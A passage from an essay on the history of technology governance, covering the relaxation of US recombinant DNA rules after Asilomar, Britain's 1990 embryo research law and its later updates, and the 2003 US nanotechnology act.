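| Primates | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
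| Fish, reptiles and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it might carry viruses able to infect people, or genes that would act in the human body. Embryonic tissue from primates and cold-blooded vertebrates needed less containment because it was less likely to carry viruses. Plants that caused disease or made toxins needed more containment.

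Suppose a biologist wants to isolate a chicken gene. She plans to cut up all the chicken's DNA, which may contain unknown viruses, so she needs a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host. She has to use one of the few EK2 combinations that NIH had certified by January 1977. In her grant application she estimates the hazard and describes her precautions. A biohazard committee at her university certifies the laboratory, and the scientists who review the grant for NIH check her judgement. If she and the reviewers cannot agree, the case can go to the national advisory committee.

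After some months she finds the bacteria that carry her gene. If she can show that this clone contains nothing harmful, she may continue at P2 and EK1. If she had started with a fragment of chicken DNA that was at least 99 per cent pure and free of harmful genes, she could have dropped one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

NIH banned some experiments at every containment level. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, deliberately clone genes for very powerful toxins such as botulinum, or release any altered organism into the environment. They also could not give microbes drug resistance that the microbes do not acquire naturally, if this could make a medicine less useful. Cultures known to make harmful products could not exceed 10 litres unless the committee allowed an exception.

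### Why NIH could relax the rules

The guidelines set containment high at first because the dangers were guesses, and called for a review at least once a year. This was close to Collingridge's recommendation that officials make decisions they can easily correct. But the guidelines did not specify what evidence would justify a lower level, or how NIH should make the change. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, former NIH director Fredrickson admits that this was a failure. The rules needed revision within six months but barely changed for two and a half years.

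The main evidence for relaxing the guidelines concerned the K-12 strain. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that biologists were very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. Much of the argument was already available, since a working group at Asilomar had made similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Fredrickson thought the people who wrote the guidelines should have consulted experts on infection much earlier. Better advice might therefore have let them relax some of the rules sooner, without any new experiment.

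NIH's 1976 impact statement gave another reason for confidence. A foreign gene usually burdens a bacterium, so an escaped strain should lose out to its natural competitors. If the altered strain began as 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its competitor, it would fall to one cell in a million after 207 generations, or between eight and nine days for a bacterium that divides every hour. The calculation depends on the gene being a burden, and NIH acknowledged that a gene for antibiotic resistance could be an advantage instead.

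Experience pointed the same way, as no experiment had caused known harm. This was weaker evidence, because a few years without an accident cannot rule out a rare disaster. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in 1978 that NIH was loosening the rules without scientific criteria. In May 1977 a plaintiff named Mack sued to block a government study designed to assess the risk directly, and the court did not rule for NIH until March 1978. Fredrickson later observed that the strict rules had also slowed the study of the risks.

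The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. NIH exempted many experiments, lowered containment requirements for others, returned more decisions to universities and at last set out a procedure for further changes. It also added more members from outside science to the advisory committee. By about 1982 little of the original oversight remained. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

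### The patent and the first companies

NIH could enforce its rules only by withholding money. At first the rules covered its own laboratories and the scientists it funded (NIH 1976). Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply them to their own grants (Congressional Research Service 1982). A company that paid for its own research could ignore them. A statute could have bound every laboratory, as Britain's later law on embryo research did.

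Commercial interest in gene splicing came before the rules. In late 1973 Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, one of Berg's students, put frog DNA into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria transcribed it into RNA. This suggested that bacteria might one day make human proteins such as insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed patents at Stanford, read about the experiment in the *New York Times* and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent.

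Stanford filed the patent application in November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter calling for a pause and three months before the Asilomar conference. Yi uses letters in the university's archives to reconstruct the quarrel that followed. Morrow refused to sign away his claim to be an inventor, and asked how anyone could patent work that NIH had largely funded. Two weeks before the conference, Reimers reported a discussion about how it would look for Stanford to seek a patent while its scientists told everyone else to go slowly. Most attendees did not know about the application. Berg knew about it and disliked patents on academic work, but he worried that publicity would derail the safety talks.

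Stanford's lawyer said that neither inventor would profit personally from the patent. In March 1975 the Patent Office gave an encouraging first decision on the technique. But both men gained a financial interest in the future of the research through biotechnology companies, just as the government was deciding how to control it. Boyer founded Genentech in April 1976 with Robert Swanson, a young investor. Cohen became an adviser to another company, Cetus.

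Cohen argued that the patent could fill the gap in the guidelines, because Stanford would require companies that licensed the technique to follow them. Yi finds little evidence that patents controlled the research in practice. A laboratory at Boyer's university, where the guidelines already applied, broke them in the race to clone insulin by using a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. The researcher had misunderstood the difference between approval and certification.

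### Twelve bills and no law

In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked President Ford to extend the guidelines to all research, including private work. A committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a new law. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978. Kennedy introduced the administration's bill in April 1977, then rewrote it heavily. Victor McElheny, who had covered Asilomar for the *New York Times*, wrote in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* that for a time the bill seemed likely to create a national commission for biology like those that regulated atomic energy.

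The hardest dispute was over how much power local governments should have to regulate the research. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted recombinant DNA research for seven months while a board of citizens studied it. The board recommended following the NIH guidelines, and the council agreed in February 1977. Kennedy wanted towns to remain free to set stricter rules, but Harvard, whose laboratories the halt had affected, wanted a federal law that would override them.

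Harvard lobbied more to shape a law than to prevent one, judging by *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's June 1978 report in the university's student newspaper. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a representative in Washington and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the override clause in a House bill, Harvard withdrew its support, and the chairman of the House committee asked its lobbyist to draft a replacement.

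Other scientists did want to prevent legislation. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that Watson had campaigned against any legislation since 1975 and regretted having supported the pause. Cohen also worked against federal control. Yi reports that Cohen declined to join Genentech partly because a direct business role would have damaged his credibility. Two critics, King and the Harvard biologist George Wald, objected that some pioneers of the technique sat on the boards of companies that hoped to sell its products.

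Money was probably not the only motive. A scientist with no company ties could still lose a discovery to a rival in a town with looser rules. Harvard researchers believed this had happened to them in 1977, when a California team published a result that the Harvard researchers said they could have pursued. But the financial ties make it harder to treat the scientists' advice to Congress as disinterested.

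The bills failed for several reasons. Scientists lobbied hard, and fear of the research was fading after the Falmouth meeting. Kennedy postponed action in September 1977. McElheny also blames hostility between the chairman of the House committee and the chairman of the subcommittee that shaped the bill. Berg believes that the prospect of a new industry did most to end interest in a ban. In the terms used earlier, a policy window had opened and a tested set of rules was ready, but the window closed before supporters of a law could agree on who should enforce the rules.

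In May 1978 Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson tried to extend the guidelines to everyone without new legislation, by asking the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to use an existing section of public health law. The department's lawyers had advised that this might exceed the secretary's authority. Congress had granted the power for other purposes, and it was of little use when officials doubted that it covered the new technology.

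### From research rules to product laws

When the revised guidelines came out, Califano asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use their existing powers to extend them to private companies. Accounts of what followed differ. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says the agencies forced private laboratories to comply. Grace calls the companies' compliance voluntary, and Walters recalls that Genentech and the drug maker Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to the NIH committee.

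Grace reports that companies followed the guidelines more strictly than most academic laboratories did, although they were free to ignore them and critics had expected that they would. Companies had reason to cooperate because an accident could have brought lawsuits and a harsh new law. They also had more money for safety equipment than universities did.

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing product laws. The FDA would regulate drugs and foods, the Department of Agriculture plants and plant pests, and the EPA pesticides and certain microbes. Regulators would look at what a product was and how people would use it, and would not treat it as dangerous merely because it was made by gene splicing.

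The framework covered companies that took no federal money, because they needed approval to sell many of their products. It also suited organisms meant for release, such as engineered crops, which the 1976 rules had banned from leaving the laboratory. jpmarken argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking that came out of Asilomar equated safety with physical containment, which helps little when an organism is meant to be released.

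Dividing the work among agencies caused friction. The government set up a five-agency committee to coordinate the work, but by the time Fredrickson's history appeared in 1991, the EPA had announced that it would stop attending until the committee was reformed. The framework dealt mainly with products and releases, so it left much of the research in companies' own laboratories to voluntary compliance.

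### Responsible foresight or a narrowed question

Supporters regard Asilomar as a successful example of responsible foresight. Scientists raised the alarm before anyone was hurt, accepted restrictions on their own work and then let the rules loosen as they learned more. Walters defends their caution even though the dangers proved imaginary, because in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating them, and biologists already knew that ordinary germs and tumour viruses could endanger laboratory workers.

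Critics, including the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky and the historian Susan Wright, argue that a small group of experts turned a broad public question into a narrow technical one. The organisers asked how to do the research safely, but not who should control it, who would profit or whether anyone should alter human genes. In this view, the guidelines also protected scientists from legislators by making the problem seem already dealt with.

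Grace's report, which MIRI published along with her study of Szilard, supports parts of both accounts. She found that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, and that experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known this. The process improved general laboratory safety, because many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes properly. It also plausibly averted regulation, but Grace does not say whether averting it was good for society, since that depends on whether scientists or the government should control such work.

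She also found weaknesses in how the scientists reached their decisions. Several scientists noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. The organisers edited the final statement after the vote and declined to publish one working group's dissent at length. Cohen and Boyer later claimed that people at Asilomar had been afraid to say what they thought, though both men had reasons to dislike the outcome.

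Grace then asked whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real, and was unsure. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. She also imagined a case in which organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. Those procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the organism could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. The good outcome of the 1970s therefore shows that scientists could agree on rules and follow them, but it is little evidence of whether those rules could have contained a serious threat.

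Historians returned to the subject around the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Yi's work strengthens the critics' case by showing that the organisers knew about the patent dispute before the meeting began. They had reason to discuss commercial interests but chose to discuss only safety. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there, which complicates the idea that public involvement threatened the research. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. In Cambridge, ordinary citizens had studied the question and reached much the same answer as NIH.

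The charge that scientists kept legislators out is only partly fair. Congress had twelve bills before it over two years, but its members were divided. Narrowing the subject had lasting effects, though some were reversible. In the mid-1980s the NIH committee began to prepare for proposals to put new genes into patients, a form of the human genetic engineering that Baltimore had excluded from discussion in 1975. By then the committee had ten years of experience, included members from outside science and met in public. It wrote its guidance about five years before the first authorised experiment in 1990.

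## Human embryo research: a British law built to meet later discoveries

The US Congress never passed a law on gene splicing, but the British Parliament passed one on human embryo research in 1990. That law is still in force and has governed several techniques that did not exist when MPs voted on it.

In July 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs. For the first time, scientists had living human embryos that nobody intended to place in a womb, and British law did not mention them.

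### The Warnock Committee

In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider "potential" developments as well as recent ones. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock report, recommended allowing research on embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

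The committee said it could respond only to what it knew and could realistically foresee, but it included a chapter on techniques that scientists might develop later. One was embryo biopsy, in which a doctor removes a cell from an IVF embryo to test for inherited disease. The committee thought this unlikely to be feasible "for some considerable time", but a London team reported the first pregnancies from tested embryos in April 1990. The committee also discussed replacing the nucleus of a fertilised egg with one from an adult, which might produce a "carbon copy" of a person or a matching organ for transplant.

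The committee's main proposal, which it called by far its most urgent, was a permanent licensing authority to keep new techniques under review. The authority would be independent of government and have a chair from outside medicine and science. The proposal did not depend on guessing correctly how the techniques would develop.

Three of the sixteen members opposed all research on embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but objected to creating embryos for research. The other nine supported the full proposal.

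### Why 14 days

The committee admitted that embryos develop continuously and that biology offers no single stage at which research should stop. It wanted a precise limit anyway, to calm public anxiety. Witnesses had suggested several:

| Suggested limit | What happens then | Who suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| about day 6 | the embryo starts to attach to the womb | some groups that gave evidence |
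| days 11 to 13 | attachment is complete | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| day 14 | – | British Medical Association |
| day 17 | early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| a few days before day 22 or 23 | the neural tube, which becomes the spinal cord, begins to close | people who thought that only the capacity for pain mattered |

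The committee based the limit on the primitive streak, a heap of cells that appears at one end of the embryo on about the fifteenth day. Two streaks sometimes form, and this is the last stage at which identical twins can arise. The committee therefore treated the streak as the start of an individual's development and set the limit just before it appears. An American government report had suggested the same limit in 1979, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, but the United States never made it law.

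Critics call the 14-day limit arbitrary. *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, a commentary from the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that supports embryo research, calls twinning an odd basis for the rule because an embryo in a laboratory will never become one person, let alone two. It adds that many people wrongly believe the nervous system appears at 14 days.

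Warnock accepted part of the criticism. She said that the committee had not chosen the number at random, but that regulation needed a clear limit and "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records much more easily than an embryo's moral status. This is a good argument for setting a limit in days, but a weaker one for choosing 14, because a limit of 17 or 28 days would also be clear.

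### The attempt to ban embryo research

A few months after the Warnock report, the MP Enoch Powell introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. According to PET's *How did we get here?*, the bill would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to place it in a patient, and would have required doctors to get a minister's permission for each IVF treatment. On 15 February 1985, MPs approved the bill in principle by 238 votes to 66 (Hansard, 1985). The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged that the vote had probably destroyed the report's chance of becoming law.

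Powell was not a minister, so his bill had little parliamentary time, and the government was too divided to give it more. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) reported that most of the Cabinet had abstained. On 7 June a supporter, Andrew Bowden, proposed letting the debate run without a time limit. But the Labour MP Dennis Skinner had used up much of the day with a speech about a by-election, so Bowden could not begin until 2.15 pm, fifteen minutes before business ended, and the bill ran out of time.

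Opponents of the bill had organised by then. Patients of Bourn Hall, an IVF clinic near Cambridge, petitioned Parliament. Scientists and doctors formed a campaign called Progress, and PET, its successor, says Progress stopped the bill. That probably overstates the campaign's role, since most MPs who voted had backed Powell and the bill failed for lack of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists also set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which began work before any law required it, so Parliament could see that licensing was practical by the time it legislated.

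The government still took no side in late 1987, when it published a legislative framework that let MPs choose between licensed research and a near-total ban. Veitch, in *UK embryo research law is now in embryo*, estimated from earlier votes that four in five MPs supported full rights for the embryo. But the estimate left out most MPs, because fewer than half had voted in February 1985.

In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. Opponents had 45 fewer votes than in 1985, and supporters had 298 more. An election had changed the membership in between, but the campaigners seem to have won mainly by gaining support from MPs who had not voted in 1985, and to have converted few opponents. The London team had published its results on embryo testing four days before the vote, which gave MPs a medical benefit to weigh against the moral objection.

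### What the 1990 Act fixed and what it left open

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* became law on 1 November. It set up the regulator that Warnock had wanted, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and made it illegal to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. Unlike the NIH guidelines on gene splicing, it applied no matter who paid for the work.

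A research licence covers one project, in one place, under one named supervisor, for up to three years. The HFEA has to be satisfied that the project needs human embryos. In 1990 it also had to find that the work was necessary or desirable for one of five purposes:

- improving the treatment of infertility
- learning about the causes of congenital disease (disease present from birth)
- learning about the causes of miscarriage
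- developing better contraception
- detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before they implant.

Parliament made some parts of the Act much easier to change than others. The table draws on the Act's main text and its second schedule, which sets out what licences may allow.

| Rule in 1990 | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| no embryo kept beyond 14 days | Parliament, with a new Act |
| no altering an embryo's genes during fertility treatment | Parliament, with a new Act |
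| no altering an embryo's genes in research | ministers, by regulations |
| the list of research purposes | ministers, by regulations |
| further bans on keeping or using embryos | ministers, by regulations |
| conditions on a particular project | the HFEA, in the licence |

The regulations in the table depend on enabling clauses. Ministers write a short legal text, which both Houses can accept or reject but cannot amend. This process is much quicker than passing an Act. Parliament also limited the purposes ministers could add to the list. A new purpose had to concern research that increases knowledge about disease or about how embryos form and develop, or that helps people apply such knowledge, so ministers could not, for example, have let a company test cosmetics on embryos.

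### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 American scientists grew human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. They took the cells from embryos about five days old, which destroyed the embryos.

Suppose a British biologist in 1999 wants to turn such cells into nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease. Her embryos are well within the 14-day limit, but the HFEA must refuse her a licence because Parkinson's disease is neither congenital nor a fertility problem. Since her purpose concerns disease, ministers can add it to the list of permitted purposes if both Houses agree. She can then reapply, but must still show that her project needs human embryos.

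The government followed this route. In August 2000, an expert group recommended allowing embryo research for more purposes. The Commons approved the new regulations on 19 December 2000 and the Lords on 22 January 2001, according to DRZE's *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001*, a summary by a German reference centre for bioethics. The regulations took effect on 31 January, less than six months after the group reported. They allowed embryo research that aimed to increase knowledge about embryo development and serious disease, or to apply that knowledge.

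The Act gave ministers the power to extend the permission, and members of both Houses had a vote on its use. Opponents could still fairly object that MPs in 1990 had heard mostly about infertility and inherited disease, and that ministers were now extending the permission to a much larger field.

### Cloned embryos and the Quintavalle ruling

Cloning was harder because it was unclear whether the Act's central definition covered cloned embryos. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of an adult cell. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", but a human embryo made this way would never go through fertilisation.

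In 2001 the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed embryo research, argued in court that cloned embryos fell outside the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 and that the regulator it created, the HFEA, had no power to license them. The High Court agreed on 15 November. The ruling left no law that clearly stopped anyone from trying to produce a cloned baby in Britain. Within three weeks, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman.

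The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and in March 2003 five judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also decided that the Act covered cloned embryos. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn explained that courts generally treat statutes as "always speaking", so judges can apply them to present conditions. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because in 1990 nobody knew of another way to make one.

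The Act prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, so the judges also had to decide whether it banned cloning outright. They held that this ban did not apply, because an unfertilised egg is not an embryo. Parliament had foreseen cloning and legislated against it, but it had followed the Warnock report in expecting scientists to clone from a fertilised egg, so the ban did not cover cloning from an unfertilised one.

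If the ruling had gone the other way, research cloning would have been effectively unregulated, according to PET's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*. The 1990 Act did not let ministers update the definition of an embryo, so the outcome depended on how broadly judges read the original wording. Parliament fixed this in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, which removed fertilisation from the main definition and lets ministers extend the definition by regulations "in the light of developments in science or medicine".

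### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in these genes can cause fatal disease. In one form of mitochondrial donation, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear material in the donor's egg with the parents' nuclear material. The child inherits nearly all its DNA from its parents and a very small amount from the donor.

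The 1990 Act let ministers authorise new kinds of fertility treatment by regulations, but not treatment that altered an embryo's genes. In 2008 Parliament kept the general ban but added a clause that let ministers permit one exception, a process designed to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, although no clinic was ready to offer such a treatment at the time.

Over the following years the HFEA convened panels of scientists to review whether the technique was safe and effective enough. In February 2015 the Commons approved regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords agreed later that month. A clinic needs a special licence, and the HFEA must also approve each patient. In July 2025 a team in Newcastle reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies after the treatment. The babies were healthy at birth, but they are too few and too young to show that the technique is safe in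 the long term.

The 2008 clause had several parts of a contingency plan well before the technology arrived: a foreseen event, a legal power and a responsible body with staff. It had no trigger, because it did not specify how much evidence of safety would be enough. The HFEA's panels and then Parliament had to decide that later.

### Embryo models made from stem cells

Scientists can now grow structures that resemble early embryos from stem cells, without using an egg or sperm. The 1990 Act does not mention these embryo models. Under the reasoning in Quintavalle, the Act can apply to an embryo however it was made, so a court might decide that a sufficiently complete model is an embryo. The 14-day limit could then apply to scientists' work only because their models had become more accurate.

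Ministers could use the 2008 clause to declare that embryo models count as embryos, but the whole Act would then apply to structures that may be unable to develop into a baby. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, wants Parliament to treat models separately from embryos. In PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, the council recommends a law against placing a model in a human or animal womb, and safeguards against developing models that could feel pain. Researchers have followed a voluntary code since 2024, much as they accepted voluntary licensing in 1985.

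No one has settled which features of an embryo model should matter morally. The biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed a framework for deciding this, which Starr (2026) describes in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*

### The proposal to move from 14 days to 28

For about 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In November 2024 the HFEA decided to recommend extending the limit to 28 days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters expect the extra time to help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders, since scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks of development.

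Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, says that respondents to the HFEA's consultation overwhelmingly opposed related proposals to loosen the research rules, and accuses the HFEA of ignoring them. Consultations attract people with strong views, so the responses are a poor guide to public opinion. Science Focus' *Public supports 14 day embryo research limit extension* describes a study in which participants largely favoured a longer limit, though some worried that it might lead to genetically altered humans.

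*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, makes a different argument for caution about any change to the rule. It credits the rule's success to its clarity and stability and to the public trust these created. If governments move the limit as soon as scientists can reach it, people may reasonably doubt that the next limit will hold.

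Ministers cannot change the limit by regulations, so an extension needs a new Act. The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the limit, and the HFEA's *Authority papers* (2026) show that the regulator expected the Council's report in autumn 2026. In early December 2026 the limit was still 14 days. The Netherlands kept the same limit in November 2026 when its Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Britain has allowed this since 1990.

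### Why the law lasted

In its *Memorandum to the Health Committee* (2014), the UK government judged that the 1990 Act "had stood the test of time well". The Act had some advantages that had little to do with its drafting. Its subject was narrow, and embryos for research come from eggs that doctors collect in clinics, so a regulator can find and count them. The main objection was moral and did not depend on dangers that might emerge later. MPs in 1990 already knew most of what they needed to decide whether destroying a ten-day-old embryo was acceptable, so the information problem in the Collingridge dilemma was unusually mild.

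Britain could also act alone, because a ban on a type of embryo research would still have worked there if another country had allowed it, although some scientists might have moved abroad. The Warnock Committee decided against waiting for international agreement because countries were at different stages and had different moral traditions. Many countries later adopted a version of the 14-day limit. American scientists use it as a guide even though it is not law there, which suggests that British researchers might have respected it without a statute. But a voluntary rule would have given nobody the power to inspect laboratories or prosecute offenders.

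The permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, probably mattered more than the 14-day limit. Its staff saw each new kind of project when scientists applied for a licence, and it could tell ministers when the law no longer fitted the research.

Embryo research also received little private money when Parliament wrote the law. Some IVF clinics were private, but no large industry depended on embryo research, and the Warnock Committee discussed a trade in embryos mainly as a future risk. Fertility treatment has since become a substantial business. More than 52,000 patients a year have IVF in Britain, and 70 per cent of them pay privately, according to Mondaq's account of a June 2026 debate, *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*. Clinics sell them extra treatments that often lack good evidence. The HFEA can publish ratings of these treatments but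 has limited power to stop their sale.

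## Nanotechnology: a preparedness law shaped by investors

Unlike embryo research in 1990, nanotechnology already had venture investors, a trade association and a forecast of a trillion-dollar market when the US Congress passed a nanotechnology law in December 2003. The law called for a "Preparedness Center" and asked officials to consider the possibility of AI more capable than people. But its main purpose was to fund research, and it set aside less than 1 per cent of the money for the agency that regulates hazardous chemicals.

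### Two kinds of nanotechnology

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of a few atoms. Around 2000, people used the word "nanotechnology" for two very different things.

Most scientists and companies used "nanotechnology" to mean materials and devices with features between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. Substances often behave differently at this scale, partly because so much of the material lies at the surface. Cutting a solid cube one centimetre wide into cubes 10 nanometres wide increases its total surface from 6 square centimetres to 600 square metres. The extra surface can make a catalyst work faster but also make a dust more harmful to the lungs. By early 2003 shops already sold sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers made with nanoscale materials.

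Eric Drexler, an American engineer, meant something far more ambitious. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would bring reactive molecules together at chosen points to build products almost atom by atom. Assemblers could also build more assemblers. In Drexler's example, if one assembler and all its descendants each copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. He expected this approach, which he later called molecular manufacturing, to make almost any product cheaply. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves in the open might spread and consume living things, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

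The warning reached a wide audience. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that scientists should give up some research on self-replicating technologies. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* described a swarm of tiny machines that hunted people. Companies that sold coatings and sunscreens did not make such machines, but they worried that customers would associate their products with them.

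### Drexler, Smalley and the assembler

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he made two objections, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems:

- A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms as well as the two that bond. An assembler would need to control all of them, but its manipulators would also consist of atoms, and there would be no room for enough of them around the reaction.
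- Some atoms would bond to the manipulator, which could then not release them in the right place.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Living cells already contain molecular machines called ribosomes, which build proteins by joining smaller molecules in a set order without gripping each atom separately. *Chemical & Engineering News* published a longer exchange between the two men on 1 December 2003, two days before the president signed the nanotechnology law.

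In that exchange Smalley pointed out that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and make only the kinds of things that living cells produce, so assemblers that relied on them could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither water nor biological parts. They would push reactive molecules together in controlled positions, and the positioning would determine which bonds formed. Smalley thought that without something like an enzyme to guide the surrounding atoms, the molecules would usually react in the wrong way or not at all.

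They therefore disagreed about whether mechanical positioning alone can control a wide range of reactions reliably. Experiments have settled little of this. In 2003 a team in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back by mechanical force. This showed that atoms do not always stick to the tool, but moving one kind of atom on a carefully prepared surface is far simpler than building a machine, and nobody has yet built an assembler.

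A government in 2003 could not have known who was right. It could have funded an inexpensive study of the question, which would have been useful whatever the answer. The House of Representatives at first proposed such a study.

### From a presidential initiative to a law

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 to coordinate research across federal agencies. Its budget was $464 million for 2001, and President Bush requested $849 million for 2004, according to *H.R. 766, Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the House Committee on Science's record of a March hearing. The committee noted that the figures are not strictly comparable because agencies had begun counting some existing research as nanotechnology.

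The initiative could have continued without a law of its own. Its supporters in Congress wanted one because it would make the funding more secure, and because a 2002 review by the National Academy of Sciences had recommended better coordination, independent advice and more research on social effects. Senators Ron Wyden and George Allen introduced a bill in January 2003, and Representatives Sherwood Boehlert and Mike Honda introduced another in February.

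Members of Congress mostly argued for the bills on economic grounds. Manufacturers lobbied for the law by warning that Europe and Japan could overtake the United States, eWeek reported. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest funder of the initiative, had predicted a world market of $1 trillion by about 2015. At least eight members used a version of that figure in the House debate, according to the Congressional Record (2003). The Congressional Research Service (2003), however, reported that scientists considered the field in its infancy, with large-scale applications 10 to 30 years away.

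Representative Brad Sherman of California expected nanotechnology, which he took to include genetic and computer engineering, to create new levels of intelligence that might protect people, compete with them or treat them as pets. He did not expect this to happen within ten years, but thought that preparing for it would take longer than that. He reminded the House that Einstein had written to Roosevelt about fission in 1939, and that several countries had to deal with nuclear weapons soon afterwards. Sherman had already secured a committee amendment that added non-human intelligence to the social questions researchers should study, SpaceNews reported.

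Other members were more concerned about tiny particles. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the science committee, separated fears that seemed closer to science fiction from "very real issues" about health and the environment. Chris Bell of Texas proposed an amendment to specify research on the toxicity of nanomaterials, but the House rejected it before passing the bill 405 to 19, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

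### What the 2003 Act required

President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on 3 December 2003. Its aims include American leadership in the field and faster commercial use, including by start-ups. It also contains several provisions about the future.

One provision of the law requires the national programme to ensure that officials consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns as the technology develops. The concerns it lists include the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Officials must fund research on these concerns, require nanotechnology research centres to address them, and hold public discussions, for example through citizens' panels.

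Another provision ordered a single study of whether the country needed standards, guidelines or strategies for responsible development. The study had to cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies, AI and encryption. On encryption, Wyden and Allen had predicted in their original bill that a quantum computer could break in 30 minutes a code that would take the best supercomputer 20 billion years.

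The American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center was to study the social, ethical and environmental effects of nanotechnology, anticipate problems and recommend ways to prevent or deal with them. The Act gave it no budget, although the original Senate bill, printed in the Congressional Record for 18 November, had proposed $5 million a year for a similar centre. The government did not build a single large institution for this work, but from 2005 the NSF funded research centres on nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

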